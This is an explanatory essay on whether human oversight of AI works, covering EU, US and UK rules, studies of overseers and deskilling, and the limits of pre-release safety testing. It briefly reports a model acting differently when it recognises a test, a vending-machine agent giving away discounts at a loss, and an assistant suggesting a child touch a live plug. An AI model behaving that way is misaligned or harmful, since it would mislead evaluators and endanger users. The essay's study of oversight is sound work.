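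The amendment also narrows which parts of a product count as safety components, a label that can make an AI system high-risk. The provider must intend the component to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI that only adds convenience or improves performance does not count, though Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that a component still qualifies if its failure would endanger health and safety. The amendment also moves machinery out of the main part of the Act. The Commission must instead write equivalent AI requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

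Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. A company that follows a standard the EU has officially recognised is presumed to meet the matching part of the law, so for many companies the standard will matter more than the article. EN 18229-1 was originally going to cover human oversight, logging and transparency. The *Human oversight guideline* (2025), which Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, issued to help companies until the standards are ready, still describes it that way. The drafters have since limited EN 18229-1 to logging, and CEN lists its publication for 30 May 2027.

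Human oversight now has its own draft standard, prEN 18229-3. The German standards body DIN published it in August 2026 as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and accepted comments until 7 October. Its table of contents lists a clause on testing for automation bias and another on cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. Article 14 requires only that overseers be aware of automation bias. If the final standard requires a demanding test, it could supply some of the proof of effectiveness that the Act lacks, though companies could still choose another way to comply.

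### Agents that act faster than people can follow

Gardhouse and colleagues object that Article 14(4) assumes people can follow what an AI system is doing in real time and can stop or undo it. Agents can break both assumptions. They may act faster than anyone can read, pass work to other agents and meet situations their designers did not plan for. A stop button helps only if someone knows when to press it, and an automatic shutdown needs a trigger that someone thought of in advance. Undoing an agent's work requires an earlier safe state to return to, which no longer exists if the agent has emailed a customer's medical records to the wrong person.

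In one experiment, Anthropic's Claude ran an office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and adjusted its stock to suit employees, but it also sold metal cubes below cost, gave large discounts to people who asked and finished the month at a loss. Someone looking at one discount might have found it reasonable, and the mistake was easier to see in the accounts, after Claude had made many similar sales. A vending machine is not a high-risk use, but an agent that manages staff or welfare claims could go wrong in the same gradual way.

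The company that sells an agent may not understand it well enough to help with oversight. It often builds the agent on another company's general-purpose model, and Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act does not require the model's provider to disclose enough for hands-on oversight. Providers of the most capable models have separate duties, including assessing the risk of losing control of those models, but the code of practice that explains these duties has little concrete advice on how people should oversee agents.

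The objection is strongest against the requirements to reverse an output and to halt safely. It is weaker against Article 14 as a whole, which never uses the words "real time" and requires measures that suit the system's level of autonomy. The draft standard has clauses on continuous monitoring, intervening after an alert, and reviewing actions afterwards. Retrospective review would probably have caught the vending machine's losses early. It would not help with a leaked medical record, so the standard will have to specify what a provider must do when an action is too fast to stop and impossible to undo.

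Baum and Laux suggest one answer, which they call anticipatory involvement. Nobody can intervene while a self-driving car brakes in an emergency, but people can decide beforehand how sensitive the brakes should be, watch how the car behaves and adjust the setting. They think this approach may remain workable for agents when live supervision does not. The overseer would have to predict which kinds of action could do harm instead of judging each action.

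Some agents may never face these requirements, because most of the Act's duties depend on a system's intended purpose, and the same office agent can draft invitations or shortlist job applicants. Under draft guidelines the Commission published in May 2026, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses throughout its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer is not enough if the same materials indicate that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. If another company adapts a system to a high-risk purpose, that company becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

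Even experts find the categories hard to apply. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 AI uses. It is unclear, for example, whether an agent that trains employees at work belongs in the high-risk category for vocational training. A legal agent that analyses leases is probably not high-risk until someone takes its analysis to court. The Act also exempts some systems that companies build and use only for research.

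### US medicine: software that doctors can review

Independent review by a doctor is only one of the Cures Act's conditions for exempting decision-support software from the device rules. There are four:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns from devices that measure the body.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or published treatment guidelines.
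3. It gives its recommendations to a health professional, not directly to a patient.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

A program that warns a doctor about two drugs that interact badly, and shows the published evidence, can meet all four criteria, but one that reads heart rhythms fails the first, however well its results are explained.

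On 6 January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on these conditions. In its 2022 guidance, it had treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. It now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, so the software no longer has to show doctors a second, inappropriate option to avoid enforcement.

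The FDA kept the requirement that the doctor can review the basis for the advice. Its guidance recommends a plain-language account of how the software works, the data behind it and the results of its clinical validation. The guidance still excludes software for time-critical decisions from the exemption, such as an alert that a patient is about to go into septic shock, because a doctor in an emergency has no time to review the reasons, however well the software explains them.

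The American condition shares a weakness with Article 14. It covers what the software allows a doctor to review, but the developer does not have to show that doctors review it or notice bad advice. Software can meet the condition even if a busy doctor accepts a hundred recommendations without once opening the explanation.

It may also encourage developers to offer an explanation that is easier to follow than the real one. Suppose a model predicts kidney failure from thousands of small details in a patient's history. To avoid FDA regulation, its developer could replace it with a simpler, less accurate model that doctors can check. Or the developer could keep the complex model and add a short list of plausible reasons. The list would help doctors only if it described what had really produced the prediction.

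### One diagnostic model under both systems

A hypothetical model reads ordinary CT scans and flags people likely to develop pancreatic cancer within two years. It relies on a texture in the scan that no radiologist can see, and nobody knows why the texture matters. A large study shows that the flags are right often enough to justify further tests.

In the EU, AI software that informs a diagnosis usually needs approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks medical devices before sale. That requirement makes the software high-risk under the AI Act. The Commission proposed moving medical devices out of the Act's main regime, as has now happened with machinery, but lawmakers rejected this in May 2026, according to Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences*. This could still change, because a pending revision of device law would make the device rules the primary framework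 (Taylor Wessing, *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, 2026).

If the model goes on sale after 2 August 2028, its provider will have to give radiologists the abilities in Article 14(4). They could have most of them in some form:

| Required ability | What the radiologist could do |
|---|---|
| Understand and monitor the model | Learn how accurate it was in the study and for which patients it works badly, and notice a sudden rise in flags |
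| Stay aware of automation bias | Know about the tendency, but have no independent view of the texture to compare with the flag |
| Interpret the output | Understand how likely a flagged patient is to develop cancer, but not what in the scan caused the flag |
| Disregard or override it | Ignore a flag, usually without any evidence from the scan for doing so |
| Stop the model | Switch it off |

The provider could therefore make a reasonable case that it complies, even though the radiologist cannot tell a true flag from a false one. Article 14's duty to make outputs interpretable takes into account the tools available, and there may be none for this texture. The radiologist can still recognize that a patient's family history might justify more tests despite a clear result, or that a badly taken scan is a reason to distrust any result. But patients depend mainly on the study and on the notified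 body that examines it.

The GDPR adds little if a radiologist makes the final decision. If the hospital let the model automatically refuse patients further tests, Article 22 would probably apply, and the use of health data would require explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. The case of a radiologist who always follows the model is less clear, and the Schufa ruling makes it risky for the hospital to assume that the radiologist's signature is enough to avoid Article 22.

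In the United States, the model would be a device because it analyses medical images, whether or not doctors could review its reasoning. A second version that found an equally mysterious pattern in the diagnoses and prescriptions in a patient's record might meet the first three conditions. It would almost certainly fail the fourth, because a doctor would still have to rely on the flag even after reading how the developer tested it.

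In both versions the FDA could require evidence that the model is safe and effective, but the developer would not have to explain why the pattern predicts cancer. US device law mostly regulates manufacturers and leaves medical practice to doctors, so it has no equivalent of the EU rule that a hospital must appoint a competent overseer. That difference matters less than it seems for this model, because the overseer could do little about an individual flag. In both the US and the EU, an outside body examines the evidence before doctors use the product.

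In the EU, the provider of a hiring program can usually assess it on its own, so the recruiter may be the first outsider able to notice that the program is unfair. Article 14 therefore matters more in hiring than in radiology, and a recruiter who cannot judge the program's rankings leaves a larger gap in oversight.

### Banks and the models their guidance omits

Banks used mathematical models to make decisions long before generative AI. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance in 2011 telling them to subject each model to "effective challenge". This meant critical analysis by people who understood the model, were independent enough to criticise it and had the influence to get it changed. These reviewers would examine whether the model's design made sense, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with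 what happened.

This is more demanding than Article 14 in some ways, since the challenger has to look for faults in the model, not only be able to switch it off. It also draws on the model's record over many cases, so nobody has to judge each one. Examining the design is harder with a large language model, because its developer is usually another company and may not be able to explain the model's answers either.

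On 17 April 2026, the US Federal Reserve (SR 26-2) and the OCC (Bulletin 2026-13) issued new guidance on model risk that excludes generative and agentic AI. Banks' general duties to manage risk still apply to these systems. The regulators also promised a request for information, which formally asks banks and the public for their views.

Because of the exclusion, a bank has detailed guidance for a conventional formula that turns income and past debts into a credit score, but not for an agent that reads an applicant's documents, searches for more information and recommends a decision. The agent is much harder to check. The regulators may be right that rules for formulas would fit agents badly, and bad guidance could lead banks to produce paperwork instead of finding errors. Until better guidance exists, each bank has to work out for itself what counts as sufficient checking of an agent.

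Other laws still limit what the bank can do with the agent. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons. A lender that cannot find out why its agent recommended a refusal will struggle to give honest reasons. The requirement protects rejected applicants, but not the bank's depositors if the agent approves too many bad loans.

In the EU, systems that assess people's creditworthiness generally count as high-risk, whether they use a formula or a language model. Under Article 26, banks meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in EU financial law, but they still have to assign competent people to oversee the system.

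Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, did not exclude AI from the model-risk principles it published in 2023. Financial authorities are still working out what more to ask for. The Bank of England held roundtables on AI in February 2026, and in June the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across the major economies, opened a consultation.

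## Can people catch the errors of a system that outperforms them?

Suppose an AI system answers a yes-or-no question about medical scans and is right 98% of the time. The doctor who oversees it is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Out of 10,000 scans, the system gets 200 wrong. The doctor disagrees with it on 180 of those, but also on 980 scans that it got right. So when they disagree, the system is right about 84% of the time (980 out of 1,160).

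A doctor who overrode the system whenever they disagreed would lower accuracy from 98% to 90%. A doctor who always deferred would leave it at 98%. A doctor who knew when to override it could raise accuracy to 99.8%, because the only errors left would be the 20 scans that both got wrong. Oversight helps only if the overseer can tell which cases the system gets wrong, which takes more than skill at reading scans.

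Let h be the share of the 180 real errors that the doctor corrects, and f the share of the 980 correct answers that the doctor wrongly overturns. Accuracy improves only if

180 × h > 980 × f

so h has to be more than about 5.4 times f. A doctor who corrects 60% of the errors and overturns 10% of the correct answers gains 10 scans in 10,000. If the second figure rises to 12%, the doctor does more harm than good.

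The task gets harder as the system improves. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an essay for general readers, asks how often doctors who are right 80% of the time could spot the mistakes of a system that is right 90% of the time. Under the same assumptions, that system would be right in 69% of its disagreements with the doctors, and h would need to be only 2.25 times f.

It is optimistic to assume that the doctor and the system make mistakes independently, since a blurred scan can mislead both. If the doctor also misread half of the system's 200 errors, while staying 90% accurate overall, they would disagree on 1,000 scans and the system would be right on 900 of them.

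Disagreements can still be useful when someone can settle them. If the hospital in the original example had a decisive further test, it could find 180 of the 200 errors by testing only the 1,160 patients on whom the doctor and the system disagree, instead of all 10,000. The doctor would then help choose which patients to test, but the test would identify the errors.

### How people and AI systems perform together

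*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. To compare tasks with different scoring, the paper uses Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A g of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

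| Performance of people and AI together | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Compared with whichever was better alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Same comparison, where people were better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Same comparison, where AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The first row shows that AI helped people. But the case for a human overseer depends on whether people improve the AI system's results, and they made those results worse where the system alone outperformed people alone.

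In one set of experiments in the review, an AI system was 73% accurate on two different tasks. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the system's advice, so the system would have done better without them. People classifying pictures of birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the advice, but their analysis cannot confirm this because the tasks also differed in other ways.

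Combinations of people and AI systems did better when people had to create something, such as a text or an image, than when they chose among fixed options. The average gain on creative tasks was 0.19, but with only 34 results it could be due to chance. Showing people an explanation of the AI system's answer, or how confident the system was, made no significant difference, which weakens the case for rules that use such tools to make oversight effective.

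The average loss of 0.23 comes from experiments with AI systems that are now old. The results also varied so much that no average would predict how one hospital or bank would do. About 85% of the results came from choices among fixed options, which is quite different from following an agent through hours of work. The difference between the last two rows may last longer, because it depends partly on how people handle advice. If it does, better AI will move more tasks into the bottom row.

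Newer work cited by In-Mind fits that pattern. The essay concludes from the meta-analysis and a 2025 paper by Rieger and colleagues that human involvement tends to make AI-based decisions less accurate when the system exceeds human expertise. It also cites a 2024 medical imaging study in which, according to its title, relying too little on AI did more harm than relying on it too much. The calculation above would predict this for any system that is usually right, because most of the doctor's objections are mistaken.

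People sometimes catch errors. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova reported in 2020 on an American child-abuse hotline where a fault in a risk-scoring tool had given some families the wrong score. Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, probably because they had learned things from the calls that the tool did not take into account.

### Automation bias

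An overseer who has worked with a good system for a year has learned that it is usually right when they disagree. Deferring to it becomes a sensible habit, which an observer would find hard to distinguish from automation bias. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) note that this bias is especially likely with reliable systems, because people then have good reason to turn their attention to other work. If nothing goes wrong for a while, this can lead to what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness".

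A doctor who reviews 100 scans a day from a system that is 98% accurate will see about two errors a day. If the system improves to 99.9%, the doctor will see one error every ten working days. Finding it will require looking at the other 999 scans just as suspiciously, which few people can do for long.

Seeing the system's answer first also changes what people notice. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a judge who sees a high score for a defendant's risk of reoffending and then pays more attention to the facts that fit it. The judge's opinion is no longer independent of the score, so the judge's agreement is weaker evidence that the score is right.

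Article 14 calls for awareness of automation bias, but awareness alone could make decisions worse. A doctor who resolves to trust the system less will mostly overturn correct answers unless the doctor also gets better at recognising wrong ones.

Governments have nevertheless relied widely on human oversight. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions that an algorithm makes alone, some preserve officials' discretion to depart from its advice, and others require that human involvement be "meaningful". Green argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect, and that the policies therefore make it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms.

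The second half of Green's argument depends on how the public reacts to a human overseer. In-Mind reports strong evidence that people are more willing to accept an AI system when a person is involved, and much weaker evidence that the person reduces the risk. Patients might choose a hospital where doctors approve an AI system's treatment plans over one where the plans are fully automatic, even if the doctors never change the plans.

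### Whether experts keep their skills

Overseers also have to remain good at the task. In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI detection tool in late 2021 and used it only on some days. They compared examinations done without the tool in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The detection rate in these examinations fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval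 1.6 to 10.5).

The doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had practiced for nearly 28 years on average, so they are unlikely to have forgotten within three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had become less motivated and focused when working without the tool. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopies with AI, and another in which doctors found fewer breast cancers on mammograms when they expected AI support. If attention is the problem, it might recover faster than a lost skill would.

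Even with the tool on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients. That is below the rate before the tool arrived, though the difference could be due to chance. A hospital that compared examinations with and without AI after the tool arrived would have concluded that the tool helped. Budzyń and colleagues think the same effect may have exaggerated the benefit of AI in earlier trials.

The study cannot show that the tool caused the decline. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Busier doctors may have searched less carefully, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The researchers adjusted for age and sex but had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

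Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest at the start, which could happen if those early figures had been high by chance. Among the five female doctors, the rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The fall among the 14 men, from 25.2% to 22.4%, was small enough to be chance. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination hardly changed.

A longer study found no such decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) followed one centre from 2021 to 2023, where half of the examination rooms had an AI tool. It compared 2,356 patients examined with the tool to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before the tool arrived kept improving even in the rooms without it, and the weaker ones stayed about the same. The study covered 53 doctors, according to *Author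 commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). It was not randomised either, and its single centre may not be typical.

Doctors in both studies continued to do many of their examinations without AI, so neither study shows what happens to doctors who always use it. A hospital would have little reason to switch off a system that clearly outperformed its staff.

### How malpractice law could push experts out

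Experts may also disappear because hospitals stop employing them. *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, 2019) argues that US malpractice law could speed this up. The law measures doctors against what a competent colleague would do. Once an AI system is demonstrably better than doctors at a diagnosis, a doctor who does not use it will fall below that standard.

Overriding the system then becomes legally risky for the doctor. In the scan example, a doctor who overrode it at every disagreement would be wrong in 84% of those cases. If a patient were harmed after an override, the patient's lawyer could point to the system's better record. A doctor who made an error by following the system would be much easier to defend. The safest course for the doctor is to defer every time, including on the 180 scans where the doctor is right.

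Froomkin and colleagues expect hospitals to keep doctors as reviewers at first. But a hospital that pays for both the system and the same number of doctors saves nothing, so it will employ fewer doctors and give each more cases to review. Eventually the doctors will have time to catch only absurd mistakes. There will be fewer jobs and training places, students will choose other specialties, and fewer people will be able to recognise a subtle error.

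The AI system's accuracy could suffer too. Most new medical records would contain the system's own diagnoses. If it consistently misread a group of symptoms and doctors treated patients accordingly, there might be no record of a different diagnosis leading to a better result. Developers would then train the next system on the old one's mistakes.

This was a forecast, and the early evidence was mixed. Froomkin and colleagues cite a survey at 17 Canadian medical schools in which fear of AI discouraged many students from choosing radiology, but also US figures from 2017–2018, when the share of applicants choosing diagnostic radiology was the highest since 2010. They acknowledge that hospitals would have financial reasons to replace doctors even if the law stayed neutral.

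They prefer a legal standard that requires both the AI system and meaningful review by a doctor. This would be expensive, and they accept that some people might be unable to afford care as a result. The experiments on human-AI combinations also suggest that reviewers make a superior system less accurate, so today's patients would be exposed to some extra errors. The benefit would come later, from doctors who still know how to diagnose and from records that do not depend entirely on the system.

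Another of their proposals avoids part of this conflict. A tax on medical AI could support a small corps of expert radiologists who would monitor the systems' accuracy, produce new training data and respond to emergencies, without having to second-guess every diagnosis. Froomkin and colleagues warn that nobody would know how large the corps should be, because the market would give few useful signals.

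### What effective oversight needs

Many researchers think oversight can work if organisations design it properly. According to Sterz and colleagues, overseers need the power to change what happens, enough knowledge to recognise a risk and avert it, control over their own actions, and the intention to do the job well. Someone supervising a fleet of self-driving taxis could lack any of these. The stop button might not work, or the screen might not show that a car has misread a road sign. The shift might be so dull that nobody could stay attentive, or the company might pay a bonus for keeping the cars moving.

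When a system outperforms its overseers, knowledge is usually the hardest condition for them to meet. But it can be enough for them to know where the system is weak, even if they do not know the right answer in every case.

Suppose 500 of the 10,000 scans come from an old machine, and the AI system gets 150 of those wrong. It makes only 50 errors on the other 9,500, so its overall accuracy is 98%. The doctor is 90% accurate on both kinds of scan. If the doctor reads all the scans from the old machine, without having to work out which ones the system got wrong, and leaves the rest to the system, errors on those 500 fall from 150 to 50 and overall accuracy rises to 99%.

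Gaube and colleagues use the term "handover" for this kind of role, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. They consider it less demanding than detecting individual errors. The doctor in the example only needs to know which machine made the scan, but someone first has to discover that the old machine is a problem, which takes records of many past cases and time to study them.

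A system can also identify some of its own difficult cases. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the system produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the system decides. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. On some tasks, this has made the final decisions more accurate. But the probability holds only on average over many cases, so the system can still be confidently wrong about a patient whose case no person reviews.

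Other measures protect the overseer's judgment. People can write down their own answer before they see the system's, which makes their disagreement more informative, though it takes longer and users tend to dislike it. Training can include examples of the system's mistakes. Employers can also remove reasons to stay silent about errors. If overseers have to file a report after each override but not after each approval, they will let some errors pass to avoid the paperwork.

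It also helps to separate using a system from overseeing it. A recruiter who has to find the best candidates quickly may not want to look for unfairness in the rankings. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, radiologists use a tool for detecting bleeding in brain scans, a senior radiologist audits their decisions, and a safety officer watches for changes in the tool's performance.

All of this is plausible, but much of it is still theory. Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that training and confidence scores have had inconsistent benefits. Only three of the 106 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed divided the work between people and AI in advance, as the hospital did with its old machine. The average gain in those three was 0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so it is still unclear whether dividing the work this way helps.

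### Testing the overseer

An organisation that relies on an overseer should therefore measure whether that person catches errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* explains why it is difficult to make this a legal test. A study of radiologists may reveal little about recruiters, and its results may no longer hold once the software or the staff changes. Some outputs have no agreed right answer, because people define fairness in ways that cannot all be satisfied at once. Without concrete standards, a company can justify almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible. The paper suggests starting with a checklist and adding an experiment if the checklist is inconclusive.

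*Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 research seminar, lists things an evaluation could measure, including how many wrong outputs the overseers detect, how many they override, whether they follow the agreed procedure, and how the whole arrangement performs over time.

One way to get the first two numbers is to put known errors into the overseer's normal work without identifying them. Airports already do something similar with X-ray software that can add the image of a weapon to the scan of a passenger's bag and record whether the screener notices it. A hospital could take old scans whose correct diagnosis is now known, attach a wrong AI diagnosis to some, and mix them all into a doctor's daily list.

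The test also has to include cases the AI system gets right. If the system is wrong 2% of the time and the doctor corrects 60% of its errors, the doctor improves accuracy only if they wrongly overturn fewer than about 1.2% of its correct answers. If a hospital reports only the 60%, readers can't tell whether the doctor makes its diagnoses better or worse.

A small test gives only a rough estimate of how many errors a doctor catches. If the doctor catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could be from about 40% to 80%. With 120 out of 200, the range narrows to between 53% and 67%. The rate of wrong overrides is even harder to measure because it has to be so low. Ten wrong overrides among 1,000 correct answers would be consistent with a true rate between roughly 0.5% and 1.8%, which is too wide a range to tell whether the doctor helps or does harm.

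Planting errors can also make overseers look better than they are. Someone who sees ten mistakes a day will be more alert than someone who sees one a fortnight, so the planted errors have to be rare, which makes the test take longer. They also have to resemble the system's real mistakes. This is hard because people most easily invent errors they already recognise, and the most worrying errors of a superior system are those that nobody has noticed. Old cases with a confirmed diagnosis help, but only with mistakes that eventually came to light.

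Testing someone who oversees an agent needs more preparation. A company could change one account number in a batch of 300 payments and see whether the overseer stops the transfer before the money leaves. The company would need a second safeguard to block the payment if the overseer missed the error. The result would apply to wrong account numbers, but might not predict whether the same person would notice if the agent chose a bad supplier.

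A doctor who does badly on the test may still be needed to hear patients' objections, but the hospital should not rely on that doctor to catch the system's mistakes. Before government agencies adopt an algorithm, Green would require them to show evidence that their proposed oversight works and then submit their case to public review. An agency without that evidence would need another safeguard or could not use the algorithm.

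## Can tests before release show that a highly capable system is safe?

For the most capable general-purpose models, lawmakers rely mainly on tests that the developer runs before release. These tests can prove that a model can do something dangerous, and they can show that it rarely fails in conditions like those tested. They cannot show that it has no hidden objectives or that it will behave well in untested situations. Some rules make little sense unless someone can show these things.

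### What the EU and California accept as evidence

Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are highly capable models with many uses. As passed in 2024, the Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must evaluate the model using standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office and keep the model secure.

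Article 55 does not name a particular test or set a pass mark. A code of practice from July 2025 gives more detail. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that follows the code can use it to demonstrate compliance until the EU has an official standard. Under the code, a company decides in advance how much risk it will accept, tests the model against those limits and reports the results to the AI Office. It must always consider four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over the model. The code also calls for outside evaluators, with some exceptions, such as when a company looks for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one.

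California's SB 53, passed in 2025, is mainly a disclosure law. Large developers must publish their approach to managing catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, including the results and how much outside evaluators were involved. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and they have a separate duty covering risks from models they use internally. Seth and Sankarapu point out that SB 53 does not require an outside audit before launch. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required third-party safety checks and a way to shut a model down, but the governor vetoed it.

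A developer can therefore comply with SB 53 by honestly describing weak tests. Disclosure still helps, because an outside researcher can see from the report that the company never tested for a particular danger. The AI Office can ask harder questions than the public can, but it also starts with evidence that the provider chose and produced.

### What a run of clean tests proves

The 3/n limit on the failure rate after n clean tests comes from a short calculation. Suppose a model fails on a share p of all requests. The chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set that chance to 5%:

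(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, a run with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so a developer would need about 4.7 million tests instead of three million to support a claim of fewer than one failure in a million.

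The essay *What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?* imagines a charity whose AI agent reads donor records, sends emails, and has instructions never to disclose confidential information. The agent passes 10,000 tests without a leak. The charity can then say that it saw no leak and that the agent passed the evaluation, but the tests don't establish that the agent will not leak in use or that it cannot leak. By the 3/n rule, the agent could still leak in up to 0.03% of cases, or about 22 times a year if it sends 200 emails a day.

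To claim that the agent cannot leak a record, the charity would need a different kind of evidence, such as a database permission that stops the agent from opening the record.

Even the 0.03% limit depends on assumptions that are easy to violate. It assumes that the tests are independent, but testers often write a small number of scenarios and then vary the wording. If the 10,000 tests were 100 versions of each of 100 scenarios, and all versions of a scenario passed or failed together, the charity effectively ran 100 tests and the limit is 3%. The limit also assumes that graders recognise every leak. If they notice only half of the leaks, the limit doubles.

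The test emails must also resemble the emails the agent will handle. An update to the model or a new group of donors can make the old result irrelevant. A thief who wants donor records will search for wording that works and then reuse it. The failure rate on ordinary emails is a poor guide to how long that search will take.

Models can also sometimes recognise a test and behave differently. More of the same tests wouldn't help then, because even three million clean results would show only how the model behaves in tests.

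### Why crash tests generalise better

A car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h should also protect them in the same crash at 30 km/h. Engineers know this because force equals mass times acceleration, and a slower car decelerates less violently. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that regulators need a causal theory like this to generalize from a few tests to many untested cases. Theory also helps researchers design drug trials. If they expect the effect of a dose to depend on body weight, they can recruit patients of different weights and apply the results to future patients of similar weight.

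Deep learning, the method behind today's leading models, has no comparable theory. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model picks up useful patterns in its data, and people usually can't tell which patterns it will use on the next request. Stanovsky and colleagues give the example of a talking toy for children that should refuse dangerous requests. A regulator tests it with six requests, and by chance all the dangerous ones contain the word "help". A model could pass by refusing any request with that word, then tell a child how to build a bomb when the child asks without using it.

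Real models have learned similar shortcuts. Stanovsky and colleagues cite one that tended to answer "yes" to any question containing the words "Do you see a", whatever was in the picture. They also mention a home assistant that, when a ten-year-old asked for a challenge, suggested she touch a live plug with a penny.

With a mathematical proof about the model, testers would not need to sample requests. But proving even a simple property, such as that a language model will start every sentence with a capital letter whatever the input, is an NP-complete problem, and such problems generally become impractical to solve as they get larger. Proving that a model never gives dangerous advice would be harder still, since someone would first have to define dangerous advice exactly.

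A large random sample of real requests can indicate how a model will behave in future, even if nobody knows how the model works. Suppose the toy's maker collects 30,000 requests at random from children who use the toy, and the toy handles all of them safely. By the 3/n rule, the toy's failure rate for similar children is then at most about one in 10,000. A model that relied on the word "help" would soon fail this test, because children ask for things in many ways. Stanovsky and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that nobody can currently know whether a benchmark of any size indicates future behavior.

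The theory matters when the regulator wants to go beyond the sample. The regulator can learn little from the 30,000 requests about how the toy will respond to children who speak another language, or to an older brother trying to trick it. Regulators also can't use Newton's law to tell how well a car that passed a frontal crash test will survive a side collision, so they test side impacts separately. But they know roughly which kinds of collision exist, while nobody can list the kinds of request a chatbot will receive.

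Stanovsky and colleagues propose that companies using deep learning systems for low-risk purposes should have to define what counts as a failure and warn users that they cannot prevent every one. For high-risk uses, they propose that a person should approve the systems' decisions. But in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people on average made results worse when the AI system was better than they were. Human approval would therefore often fail to provide the guarantee of safety that tests cannot give.

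### When models outgrow the tests

A developer could avoid many of these difficulties by showing that a model is too weak to do serious harm. If the model cannot carry out a cyberattack even with help from expert testers, it matters much less whether it would refuse. This argument is getting harder to make, at least for the abilities that AI research requires.

The evaluator METR measures these abilities with a "time horizon". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the time a human expert needs for tasks that an AI agent completes with a given reliability. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed at about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours, though the model itself may need only minutes.

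*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon and reported that it was about 50 minutes for the best models. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimisation.

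METR needed harder tasks because the old ones had become almost too easy for models. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released early that year, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. There were few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long people would need for them.

The top of that range matters most for safety. Suppose a regulator wanted extra safeguards for any model that could succeed at 40-hour tasks half the time. The best estimate for Opus 4.6 was far below 40 hours, but the evidence could not rule out that the model had passed that limit.

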